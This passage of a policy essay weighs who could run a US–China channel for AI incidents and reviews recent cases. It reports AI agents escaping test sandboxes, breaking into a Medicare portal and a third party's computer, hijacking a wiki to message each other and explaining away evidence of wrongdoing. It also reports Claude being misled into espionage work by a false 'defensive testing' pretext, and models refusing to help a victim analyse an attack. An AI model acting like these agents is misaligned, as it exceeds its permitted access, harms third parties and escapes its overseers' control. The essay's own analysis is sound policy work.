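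Scientists do poorly on most of the six conditions for owning the incident channel. They don't control the conduct that a complaint would be about, and they rarely have first-hand knowledge of incidents. They share the danger only as everyone else does, because they would not be responsible for a runaway model. Their counterparts have similar expertise but not always similar standing, as Panofsky found when his private committee met employees of a weapons programme. Neither government has publicly given them a mandate. Kyle Chan of Brookings, which has its own Track II, said in October that it was important to have an official dialogue with a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

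Scientific academies and unofficial dialogues score well only on regular private contact, and even that has sometimes been interrupted. The American academy suspended its Soviet seminars and its Chinese exchanges because of how those governments treated people. Even scientists who are insulated from their own government's disputes can break off contact as a matter of conscience.

### Preparing a channel for someone else

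Supporters of the academies can reply that scientists do not need to run a channel to make it work. American and Chinese experts could draft the missing definition of an AI incident in both languages, as they did with the nuclear glossary, so that a duty officer would know what the other side meant by "loss of control". They could also rehearse warnings using invented incidents, so that nobody would have to disclose a real one. Chan suggested that the governments begin with limited sharing, including discussion of incidents that are already public, and academics could discuss those incidents now.

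This task is more realistic than the one the nuclear experts faced. They had to persuade Beijing to start official talks and mostly failed, whereas Xi has already agreed to the AI channel.

Academies could also keep some contact going if a crisis closed the official line. In July 2025 an American delegation went from a Track II meeting in Shanghai to Beijing, where it held discussions at the US embassy and the Chinese foreign ministry, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Fall 2025 Bulletin* (2025). Scientists who meet with both governments can tell each what the other might accept. They would be too slow for an emergency, but they could help reopen the official line.

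Unofficial dialogues could also help to end official talks. After one round of unofficial nuclear talks in Shanghai, Chinese experts' gloomy views of American intentions reached senior officials. An analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists thought it highly likely that these views contributed to Beijing's decision to suspend official talks. Any honest channel carries this risk, which is probably worth taking.

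Money may be a more immediate problem. The US National Academy of Sciences cut its spending on federally sponsored studies in 2025 as the Trump administration cancelled science grants (Zhang, 2026, *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*). Its arms control committee also has private sponsors, who could pay for an AI dialogue without asking Washington. They would have to keep paying even in years when the dialogue seemed to achieve nothing, which the Pentagon's agency eventually refused to do.

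## The case for AI companies

Academics would usually hear of an AI accident second-hand, so it might be simpler to connect the companies themselves. They build the frontier models, keep the logs of what the models do, and can switch off those that run on their own machines. They resemble a navy more than any ministry does, because their own people run the system that goes wrong, are usually the first to notice the problem, and can order the system to stop.

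Asia Society writes that expertise in developing, testing and deploying frontier models ultimately rests with small teams inside the leading laboratories. A Treasury official who received a warning about a model would soon try to reach one of those teams. If the teams could call each other, they wouldn't have to wait for officials in two capitals to find the right person and explain the problem.

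### From an alert to a shutdown

Suppose an AI company is using an agent to write its software, and the agent starts copying passwords it doesn't need. Automated monitoring would probably flag this, and an engineer on call would read the logs. The agent might have misunderstood its task, someone might have hijacked it, or it might be working around its restrictions. If the matter looked serious, the engineer would bring in the security and safety teams to find out what the agent had accessed and whether copies were running elsewhere. Engineers can stop a single agent by ending its process and cancelling its passwords, but senior executives would normally decide whether to withdraw a model that paying customers depend on.

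The Frontier Model Forum, an American industry body, distinguishes incident response from incident reporting in its slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response*. During a response, a company's internal teams and the affected parties act in real time and share information in several directions. Reporting comes afterwards, within a set period, and typically runs one way, from industry to an authority. A warning that a model has just escaped control is part of the response, which is a good reason to keep the responders close to the channel. Formal reports can be very late. According to the magazine Information Age, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and nobody told the Australian government until September.

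It is not always clear who inside a company would make the decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. The institute campaigns on AI risk and judges companies severely, but unclear authority matters a good deal here because companies may lack the clear chain of command that a warship has.

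A developer also controls only the models on its own servers. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that people can modify and use a downloaded model without its developer's knowledge or control, and that almost all Chinese models are open. If criminals run GLM-5.2 on rented computers, Z.ai can neither see them nor stop them. An American company with a closed model can see how it is used and cut criminals off if it notices them. Chinese developers would therefore have little power over the misuse of their released models, which is what Bessent has complained about most. They would still have full control of models in training or not yet released.

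### Two industry bodies

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious body to represent American developers. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not a member. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an information-sharing agreement, after it spent about a year working out with their experts and lawyers what they could tell each other (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

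The agreement is voluntary. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers flaws in models, such as a new jailbreak or a way to poison training data, and attempts to break into models or manipulate them. It also covers "capabilities of concern", such as skill at cyberattacks, help with biological weapons or the ability to act autonomously. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared this kind of information, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum is also passing on the methods behind classifiers that Anthropic and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency built to guard against nuclear misuse, according to Asia Society.

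These categories do not include incidents in progress, though a member could probably describe one as a flaw or a capability. According to *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. Briefing the government is also voluntary. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information.

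The nearest Chinese equivalent is the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), a consortium that works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In December 2024 it launched six safety commitments, which 17 companies signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is not listed among the first signatories. AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) obliges each company to name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a specialist team and test models before release. The companies also promise to protect data, disclose what their models can and cannot do, and study frontier risks such as agents that escape control.

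One commitment, on incident response, requires emergency procedures and a clear assignment of responsibility. But it concerns the security of the hardware and software that AI runs on, so it might not cover a model that misbehaves on secure servers. The AIIA has since turned to agents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that 13 Chinese companies signed separate commitments on agent safety, and that the AIIA has been running security tests and collecting good practices from cloud providers.

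These promises may matter more than their voluntary form suggests. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) notes that recommendations from AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The Forum has no comparable way to shape American law.

The two bodies would still be poorly matched. One is a nonprofit with six members, and the other is a much broader group under a ministry, whose signatories include arms of China Telecom and China Mobile. Neither seems able to order a member to shut down a model. A channel between the two associations would therefore give up the main advantage of using companies, and one between individual developers would probably work better.

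### Contacts between developers

The best-known contacts took place in Geneva in July and October 2023, and the Financial Times revealed them the following January. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere sent scientists and policy experts to discuss the risks of AI with Chinese experts. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reports that the governments knew about the meetings. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organization that usually works on armed conflicts, led the talks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*.

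The Italian headline is misleading, because the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent, and Google DeepMind was briefed but did not take part, according to DailyAI. The meetings connected people who built models with people who studied them, so they were closer to the Track II dialogues than to the talks between Weinel and Alekseyev. Trivium China's *Subbing in industry* (2024) asked whether companies and experts could do what governments could not. The governments held their own talks in Geneva four months later.

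Developers from both countries have also made the same safety promises. At the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and more Chinese companies had joined by February 2025, according to MLex (2025). Each signatory promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. A company can keep these promises without speaking to a foreign rival. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* judged in 2025 that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had kept their promises.

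Singer thought in January 2025 that companies on both sides could provide "temporary scaffolding" until their governments built something permanent. Companies seem to have built little of it. People from industry attended the October 2025 meeting in Beijing, and CnAISDA held a closed-door session on frontier AI and critical infrastructure in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Neither meeting is a standing channel between an American developer and a Chinese one, and there is no public sign that one exists.

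In April 2026, Anthropic had reason to warn others because its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. The company set up Project Glasswing to help other organizations secure their systems before attackers acquired the same ability. By July, the project had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, although Chinese banks and power companies would presumably have welcomed the help.

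### The Paris Call

Companies and governments came closer to an alert system on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories, with six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere and Sakana AI. The declaration remained open to others. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI.

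The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Bessent still took part in the discussions. Google has no general objection to such documents, since it joined Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in signing the ten Dumfries House Principles on responsible development. LaCasse reported this on 4 December in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. No Chinese company appears on either list of signatories.

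Macron announced that the participants had committed to sharing alerts better after a serious incident, but the declaration's wording is more cautious. The signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but on incidents they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration sets no deadline and names no office to receive an alert. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

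Still, the Paris Call covers alerts between companies, between governments, and between the two, which is broader than the line Trump and Xi approved. The developers also agreed to build ways to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. OpenAI currently has nobody in China to warn under the Paris Call, but if a Chinese developer signed, both companies would at least have accepted the same general duty to warn.

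### Why rivals would hesitate to call

If DeepSeek told OpenAI that a new model had broken out of its test environment, OpenAI would learn how capable the model was and that DeepSeek was having trouble with it, and both facts have commercial value. Trade secrets and antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree to, would make each side's lawyers cautious. Describing a security flaw to a competitor is usually defensible, but agreeing with one to delay a release could look like a cartel, even if both companies did it for safety. The Forum needed about a year of legal work for an agreement among companies that all come from one country. Adding a Chinese member would also raise export control issues, and China now has its own export controls for AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

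American developers also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. The smaller model can reach 80% to 90% of the larger one's performance with much less computing power, according to The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors*. Companies routinely distil their own models, but the American developers object to competitors distilling theirs in breach of their terms of service. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting this, according to the article *Frontier Model Forum*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. The American body best placed to run a channel to Chinese developers is therefore also helping its members detect copying by those developers.

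Anthropic has gone further than most in restricting Chinese access. In September 2025 it announced that it would stop serving companies anywhere that were more than half owned by companies from countries such as China. It may have had good security reasons for this, as for keeping Mythos from a Chinese think tank, but an engineer in Beijing would be unlikely to think of contacting Anthropic first when something went wrong.

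The American and Soviet navies did not compete for customers, and neither expected information about a collision to help the other build better ships.

### Companies and their governments

Asia Society reports that close cooperation between Washington and the leading American developers can reinforce Beijing's view that these companies are becoming part of the national-security state. The Top Secret tests of Anthropic's models and the June executive order lend this view some support. A Chinese engineer who called an American laboratory would have to assume that an intelligence agency might hear about it. But Washington also imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, which it would be unlikely to do to a company it considered a trusted part of the state.

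Americans have a similar view of Chinese companies, with at least as much reason. Singer writes that Chinese industry has more explicit ties to government than Western industry does, and notes that Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report. But Chinese companies do not always do what officials want. According to Asia Society, some reportedly resisted when the government tried to inventory the data they hold.

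These ties arouse suspicion, but they don't let a company make commitments on its government's behalf. If an agent escaped from an American developer and got into a Chinese hospital network, the developer's engineers could tell the hospital's engineers how to block it, probably faster and better than anyone else. But they could not credibly promise that no American agency was behind it, or stop Beijing from retaliating. A navy is part of the state, so it could at least answer for its own ships.

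### A seat behind the officials

Singer's more recent proposal avoids much of this difficulty. Governments would hold the talks, and the US government would work closely with developers, who know their products best and can help keep the talks from giving away intellectual property or national security information. Officials should use that expertise while remembering that the companies have their own interests. Singer also proposes that neither side share specialized knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the danger, or explain how it tries to get models to disclose sensitive data.

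For the incident channel, this could mean that an official answers the call and a developer's engineer joins within minutes. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, also wants "lab-level expertise" in the room. But the best-informed adviser may work for the company that caused the accident, and would then have a strong incentive to call it minor. CAISI or another developer would need to check the advice, although a competing developer might be tempted to exaggerate the accident's severity.

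Judged against the six conditions, AI companies have the best claim of any candidate to command over the conduct complained of, provided the model is still on their own servers. They have excellent first-hand knowledge of their own systems, but a rival developer can't see what happens in another company's data centre and has to take that company's word for it, whereas a navy involved in a near miss sees the incident itself. The companies also share a danger, because one bad accident could bring stricter rules for all of them, but an accident at one company may also send customers to another.

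An OpenAI engineer and a DeepSeek engineer would have comparable skills, and each could get their own company to act. They have no known regular contact, public or private. They also have no mandate, because Trump and Xi have not publicly given developers any part in the channel. The two leaders could quickly give them one by requiring each major developer to name someone who will answer the government's call at night.

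## Whether AI produces encounters that a channel could manage

An engineer who agreed to take such calls might wait years for the first one. Naval officers never had this problem, because their ships and aircraft met repeatedly. In February 2017, for example, a Russian attack aircraft passed within 200 yards of the destroyer USS *Porter* in the Black Sea, flying at 300 feet and more than 500 knots, as Moss recounts for the U.S. Naval Institute. A small mistake could have killed the pilot and some of the crew. Each side saw the other and knew which country it came from, so they could disagree about whether the pass was dangerous, but hardly about whether it had happened.

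Encounters like this gave the annual review a list of cases and gave officers a reason to attend. AI developers in San Francisco and Hangzhou can work for years without one because they train their models on separate machines, and when something goes wrong, usually only the company's own staff can see it. Officials at a US–China review would then have no cases to discuss. They could exchange statements of principle, but after a meeting or two senior officials would start sending deputies, and a minister who wanted to show displeasure would find this the easiest meeting to cancel. In 1980 a legal adviser helped save the naval review by pointing out that the US Navy had eight violations to raise. An adviser defending an AI review would need similar cases to cite.

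The objection that AI produces no encounters for a channel to manage was close to the truth until about 2025. Since then, AI agents have broken into other people's computers, and a military has prepared to use force because of an AI's mistake. These are encounters of a sort, but how far they could sustain a channel depends on who saw them, who could prove the cause, and whether both sides had something to lose.

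### The Chinese ship

One 2026 incident did involve both the United States and China. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an American intelligence report from that spring, during the war with Iran, which said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's manifest, then used AI to write up the findings. Military aircraft were in the air and personnel were preparing to board when a closer review showed that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

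A boarding could have killed people on both sides, so the danger was much like that of a Cold War encounter, but only the Americans understood it. The Chinese crew may have noticed aircraft but could not have known why they were there, and there is no public sign that Washington told Beijing anything before CNN published the story on 18 September. The proof of what had gone wrong was in the analyst's exchange with the chatbot, which the Chinese could not read. The public account is also limited. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and did not specify what the ship was actually carrying.

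The incident channel would probably not have helped on the day. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the model was under direct human supervision, so there was no runaway system to report. The officers planning the boarding did not know that AI had caused a mistake, and once they knew, there was no longer a boarding to warn anyone about. They could have asked the Chinese what was on board, but a question about a ship belonged on a military line. The AI channel could have been useful afterwards, for explaining how the mistake arose and what the Americans had changed. Shen Yi, who studies cyberspace governance at Fudan University, told Feng that this kind of cooperation need not involve sharing core algorithms or military models.

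### Spying with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to spy on about thirty organisations around the world. The company had first noticed this in mid-September. The operators told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, and Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. A small number of the break-ins succeeded. Beijing did not accept the accusation, and its spokespeople said China opposes hacking.

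Anthropic could document what Claude had done because the operators were using its servers, but it did not publish enough for outsiders to check the link to the Chinese state. If Anthropic was right about that link, the attack was deliberate, and a warning line would not have helped because the government that would have had to send the warning was behind it. That government would also have had little to lose except some embarrassment.

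A more serious accusation followed a year later. US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several American agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) attributes this to a New York Times report of 4 December. Artex can automate attacks and lets hackers target several organisations at once. The accusation came shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami, and American officials would find it hard to leave it out of any review of AI incidents.

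INCSEA offers one way to handle espionage. It allowed Soviet trawlers to keep spying on American ships but required them to stay a safe distance away. The two governments could similarly tolerate spying but promise not to release autonomous agents into hospital or power networks, where a mistake could kill people. This promise would be much harder to enforce than a distance between ships, which a captain can see, because the most careful intruders in a network go unnoticed.

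### Agents that nobody was watching

Runaway AI agents are a better subject for a channel, because nobody intended the harm. None of the known cases seems to involve a Chinese victim, but an Australian case shows what to expect. In November 2026 the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about OpenAI's breach of a Medicare data portal, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build a timeline.

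Between four and five in the morning on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards that OpenAI normally puts on its public models. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian institute, it broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

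The first message came 83 days after the break-in, even though Australia and the United States are allies. Australia's data and OpenAI's reputation were both at risk, but the Australians had not seen the encounter and depended on the company to explain it. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. A Chinese leader would have had at least as much reason to speak about the breach publicly.

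Anthropic took even longer to find one of its own cases. In January 2026 the company gave an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but someone had set up the test environment incorrectly and it did. The model reached a third party's computer, found a password in a file, gave itself lasting access and read someone's personal information. Anthropic discovered this in August and disclosed it on 9 September, according to Wu's Xinhua report *美企披露又一起AI模型侵入第三方系统事件* (2026).

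An emergency line would have been useless in both cases, because nobody knew there was anything to warn about. An annual review would have worked well. By the time it met, the developer would have known the facts and the danger would have been over, so the two sides could have concentrated on preventing a repeat. The navies needed both an urgent route for complaints and a regular meeting, and the meeting may be easier to copy for AI.

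An agent that does obvious damage would attract attention sooner. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had carried out an entire attack on it, but did not say whose agent it was. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own and had broken out of a supposedly isolated test, according to *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

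Both companies are American, but a Chinese model helped deal with the accident. Leading American models declined to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, as *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026) recounts. Presumably nobody in China took part.

### When a fault looks like an attack

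If the agent had attacked a Chinese bank, the bank's engineers would have found an intruder using the same methods as a human spy. They might have traced it to computers in the United States, but they still would not have known whether a government had sent it. Beijing could have asked Washington, but Washington might not have known either. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) compares the proposed channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1987. Each government uses those centres to send notices about its own actions, which it understands. AI companies hold the knowledge about their models, and the US government mostly relies on them to volunteer it.

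A channel could be far too slow for some AI incidents. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that leaders could have only minutes to judge whether the other government was responsible if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation. Al-Sayed adds that some civilian and military systems are entangled, and that the 2022 American nuclear policy leaves room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. No known runaway agent has come close to causing such a crisis. In the closest call so far, over the Chinese ship, an AI error gave the Americans a false picture of China, and no machine on the Chinese side had done anything.

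According to EconoTimes's summary of his autumn 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argued that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning, and a common understanding of how to respond to one. Without these, either government could mistake a technical event for an attack. LaRoche cited Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication.

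LaRoche is right that the criteria are missing, and choosing them will be difficult. The American definition of a "control incident" covers runaway agents but not people who misuse a model. However, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that in September American negotiators proposed a channel for AI-related national security incidents. Which real cases qualify depends heavily on which of these two tests is used.

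| Case | Control incident? | National security incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | Probably | Doubtful |
| OpenAI agent at Hugging Face | Yes | Doubtful |
| Anthropic model on a third party's computer | Probably, despite the faulty test setup | Probably not |
| False intelligence about the Chinese ship | No | Yes |
| Espionage with Claude | No | Yes |

A channel limited to control incidents would have missed the two cases that involved China. Limiting it to national security would have covered those two, but they are the cases that one government or the other would have been least willing to discuss, and the channel would have missed the accidents from which both could learn. The emergency line and the regular review should probably have different thresholds. The line could be for events that the other side might mistake for an attack, whatever caused them, and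 the review could cover less serious control incidents.

If the threshold for using the channel is too low, duty officers will receive a stream of trivial notices and stop reading them carefully. If it is too high, the line may go unused until a serious incident, when nobody will have experience with it. AI developers have no settled practice to borrow. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that the industry does "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misaligned behaviour. The two governments should at least find it easy to agree that any sign of an AI agent in a nuclear command network justifies a call. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that security experts from both countries have proposed putting nuclear systems off limits to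 AI and creating a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

Bessent has described a line on which each government warns the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes. Under INCSEA, complaints mostly came from the side that felt endangered. That approach suits AI better, because the victim may notice an incident first. The channel should therefore let a government ask "Is this yours?" without accusing anyone. The other government will often not know yet, but saying so is still useful if it replies quickly and then finds out.

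### What could take the place of encounters

Several proposals aim to get the two governments talking before an emergency. In the week of the September summit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argued in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls for a light but formal mechanism for giving notice of incidents and sharing information. Koh's report for the same institute, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draws on the experience of the MMCA. The MMCA is a sobering model because Beijing has repeatedly interrupted its talks.

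Lonergan classifies the September agreement as a confidence-building measure. It is voluntary and has no means of verification. A government that receives a warning therefore has to rely largely on experience to decide whether to believe it, and the two sides need some way to gain that experience.

At a minimum, the two sides could exchange routine test messages. An operator in Washington would send a short message at an agreed time, and one in Beijing would acknowledge it. This would show that the equipment works and that someone is monitoring it, and a missing reply would be informative during a political quarrel. But the operators could do this for ten years without learning anything about AI or how the other side makes decisions.

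Advance notices would give the channel substantive messages to carry. A 1980s report associated with Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner (Warner had signed INCSEA) envisioned risk reduction centres that would keep a 24-hour watch. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), the two sides would also use the centres to exchange information on actions that the other could misinterpret. The US and China could use an AI version to announce the release of an open-weight model with strong hacking skills, which nobody can withdraw once it is out, or a large test in which agents will have internet access.

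The other side could check some of these notices. If Beijing says that a model will come out on Tuesday, Washington will know by Wednesday whether it did. Small, checkable promises would let each side build a record of honesty without waiting for an accident, and new models come out often enough to keep the operators busy. The weakness, which Al-Sayed identifies, is that neither government can announce what its companies have not told it.

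Exchanging near-miss reports would be the closest equivalent to the naval review. The two governments could begin with published cases, which Beijing is clearly reading. On 17 September, China's Ministry of State Security published an article about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German programmers' wiki to exchange messages, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026). In a private exchange, Chinese officials could have asked how OpenAI discovered the agents and what it changed in response.

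Anthropic at first blamed its incidents mainly on operational problems such as faulty test setups. After further investigation, Wu reports, it found that the models had also explained away evidence that they were doing something wrong and had taken harmful risks to finish their tasks. These details would be worth discussing, since Chinese developers would want to know whether their own models do the same.

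The review will be hard to balance because all the runaway agents described above came from American companies. Chinese companies may have had fewer accidents or disclosed less about them. If only the Americans bring cases, the review will become an inquiry into American failures, and they will stop bringing cases.

Joint exercises could correct this by giving both sides the same invented case. They might replay the Medicare breach with a Chinese health agency as the victim. A Chinese duty officer would ask whether the intruder was American, and the American team would have to find the right developer, get an answer and decide how much to pass on. The two sides would then swap roles. The exercise would show how long each step takes and where messages get stuck, perhaps in an inbox for public tip-offs. Exercises work best when the participants are the people who would take the real call. But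 an exercise cannot reproduce the fear of a collision, and either government could postpone one without giving up anything it needed that week.

### How to tell whether a habit has formed

The best evidence that a channel had worked would be a session held on schedule while other official contacts were suspended, as the naval review was in 1980. A session held after new sanctions would be weaker evidence, because governments impose sanctions routinely. Counting meetings or messages would not settle the question, since the two sides can easily keep talking while relations are good.

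What the participants said would matter too. At some point, one side should disclose an incident that the other did not know about, even though doing so hurts its own interests. When one side complains, the other should make a change that the first can see before the next meeting, as when the US Navy changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers. In an unannounced exercise, the answer to "Is this yours?" should be accurate and come faster than it did the year before.

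Outsiders would see little of this, because a review that encourages candour has to be private. But they could see whether the same people kept attending and whether anyone objected when a meeting was at risk. In 1985 the US Navy protested when the defense secretary put conditions on the talks. If American and Chinese officials defended an AI review in the same way, it would mean they had come to need it for their own work.

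## What can be shared when knowledge is dual-use and commercially secret

Officials who valued an AI review enough to defend it would still have to decide what they could safely tell each other. Much of what they know about AI incidents is dual-use, meaning it helps attackers as well as defenders. Much of the rest belongs to companies, which could lose business if a competitor learned it.

### When a warning teaches the attack

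Suppose an American AI model finds a flaw in the software that runs hospital ventilators, and the US government wants to warn China. A useful warning would name the software and describe the flaw so that Chinese hospitals could protect themselves. But a Chinese intelligence officer could use the same description to break into any hospital that was still unprotected, including American ones.

Sending only the patch would still be risky. The ExploitBench tasks start from a patch, and the best model in CAISI's comparison reached more than half of the markers of a successful attack. Anyone with a model that capable can turn a patch into at least part of an attack on people who have not installed it.

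A software flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has the patch, but a full account of a biological incident could still be dangerous years later. If a model had helped someone past a difficult step in making a pathogen, the account would include both the step and the advice that worked.

Describing a test can be risky too. If CAISI explained how it checks whether a model can help make a nerve agent, its Chinese colleagues would learn which steps American experts consider hardest. They would also learn what CAISI doesn't check, and a developer that wanted to hide a capability could train its model to pass the test.

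### Six messages, from safest to riskiest

A government can still say a lot without going that far. The table divides a possible warning into six messages, ordered from least to most sensitive.

| Message | What the receiver could misuse | Who could release it |
|---|---|---|
| That an incident happened | Little, apart from the embarrassment to the sender | Either government, once the developer or the victim has told it |
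| Its effects | Knowledge of which targets are weak | The victim, or the victim's government |
| The kind of model | A hint of how capable the developer's models are | The developer |
| The cause | A method of attack, until someone fixes the flaw | The developer, with the maker of the flawed software |
| The test method | Expert knowledge of weapons or hacking, and of what the tester would miss | The tester, or a security agency if the test is classified |
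| The model itself | Everything the model can do | The developer, subject to export controls |

The order is a judgement, and some incidents would change it. News that an agent had shut down a military network would be more sensitive than the name of the agent's developer. An open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 is already public, so the most sensitive information left is how to test it. The cause of a break-in also becomes much safer to discuss after users have installed a fix.

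This suits a channel with both an emergency line and a regular review. During an incident, the receiver mainly needs to know that something has happened, what it is doing and what kind of system is behind it. Engineers can often block an intruder if they know which internet addresses and accounts it is using, even if they don't know how it got in. The two sides could leave the cause for the review, when sharing it will often be harmless.

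In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh instead propose limiting the channel to factual, technical information about incidents and excluding intelligence, disputes about AI policy, and attribution (establishing who was behind an attack). This would keep out the subjects most likely to start a quarrel, but the technical information it allows includes the facts that are most dangerous to share. A statement such as "that agent belongs to one of our companies" doesn't reveal how to carry out an attack, and it may be what the other government most needs to hear. Whether their rule would allow it depends on how strictly the two sides interpret "attribution".

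### Research on cooperation between rivals

The 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* addresses the broader question of what rivals can safely work on together. Its authors, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and twenty colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Scott Singer, chose four kinds of safety work on which countries had begun to cooperate or experts had urged cooperation.

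For each kind, they considered four dangers. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, or it might mainly help the rival. It might expose secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure, or let a partner do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They based their ratings on argument and examples, without an experiment or a survey.

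| Kind of work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

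Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are agreed definitions and procedures, and infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research.

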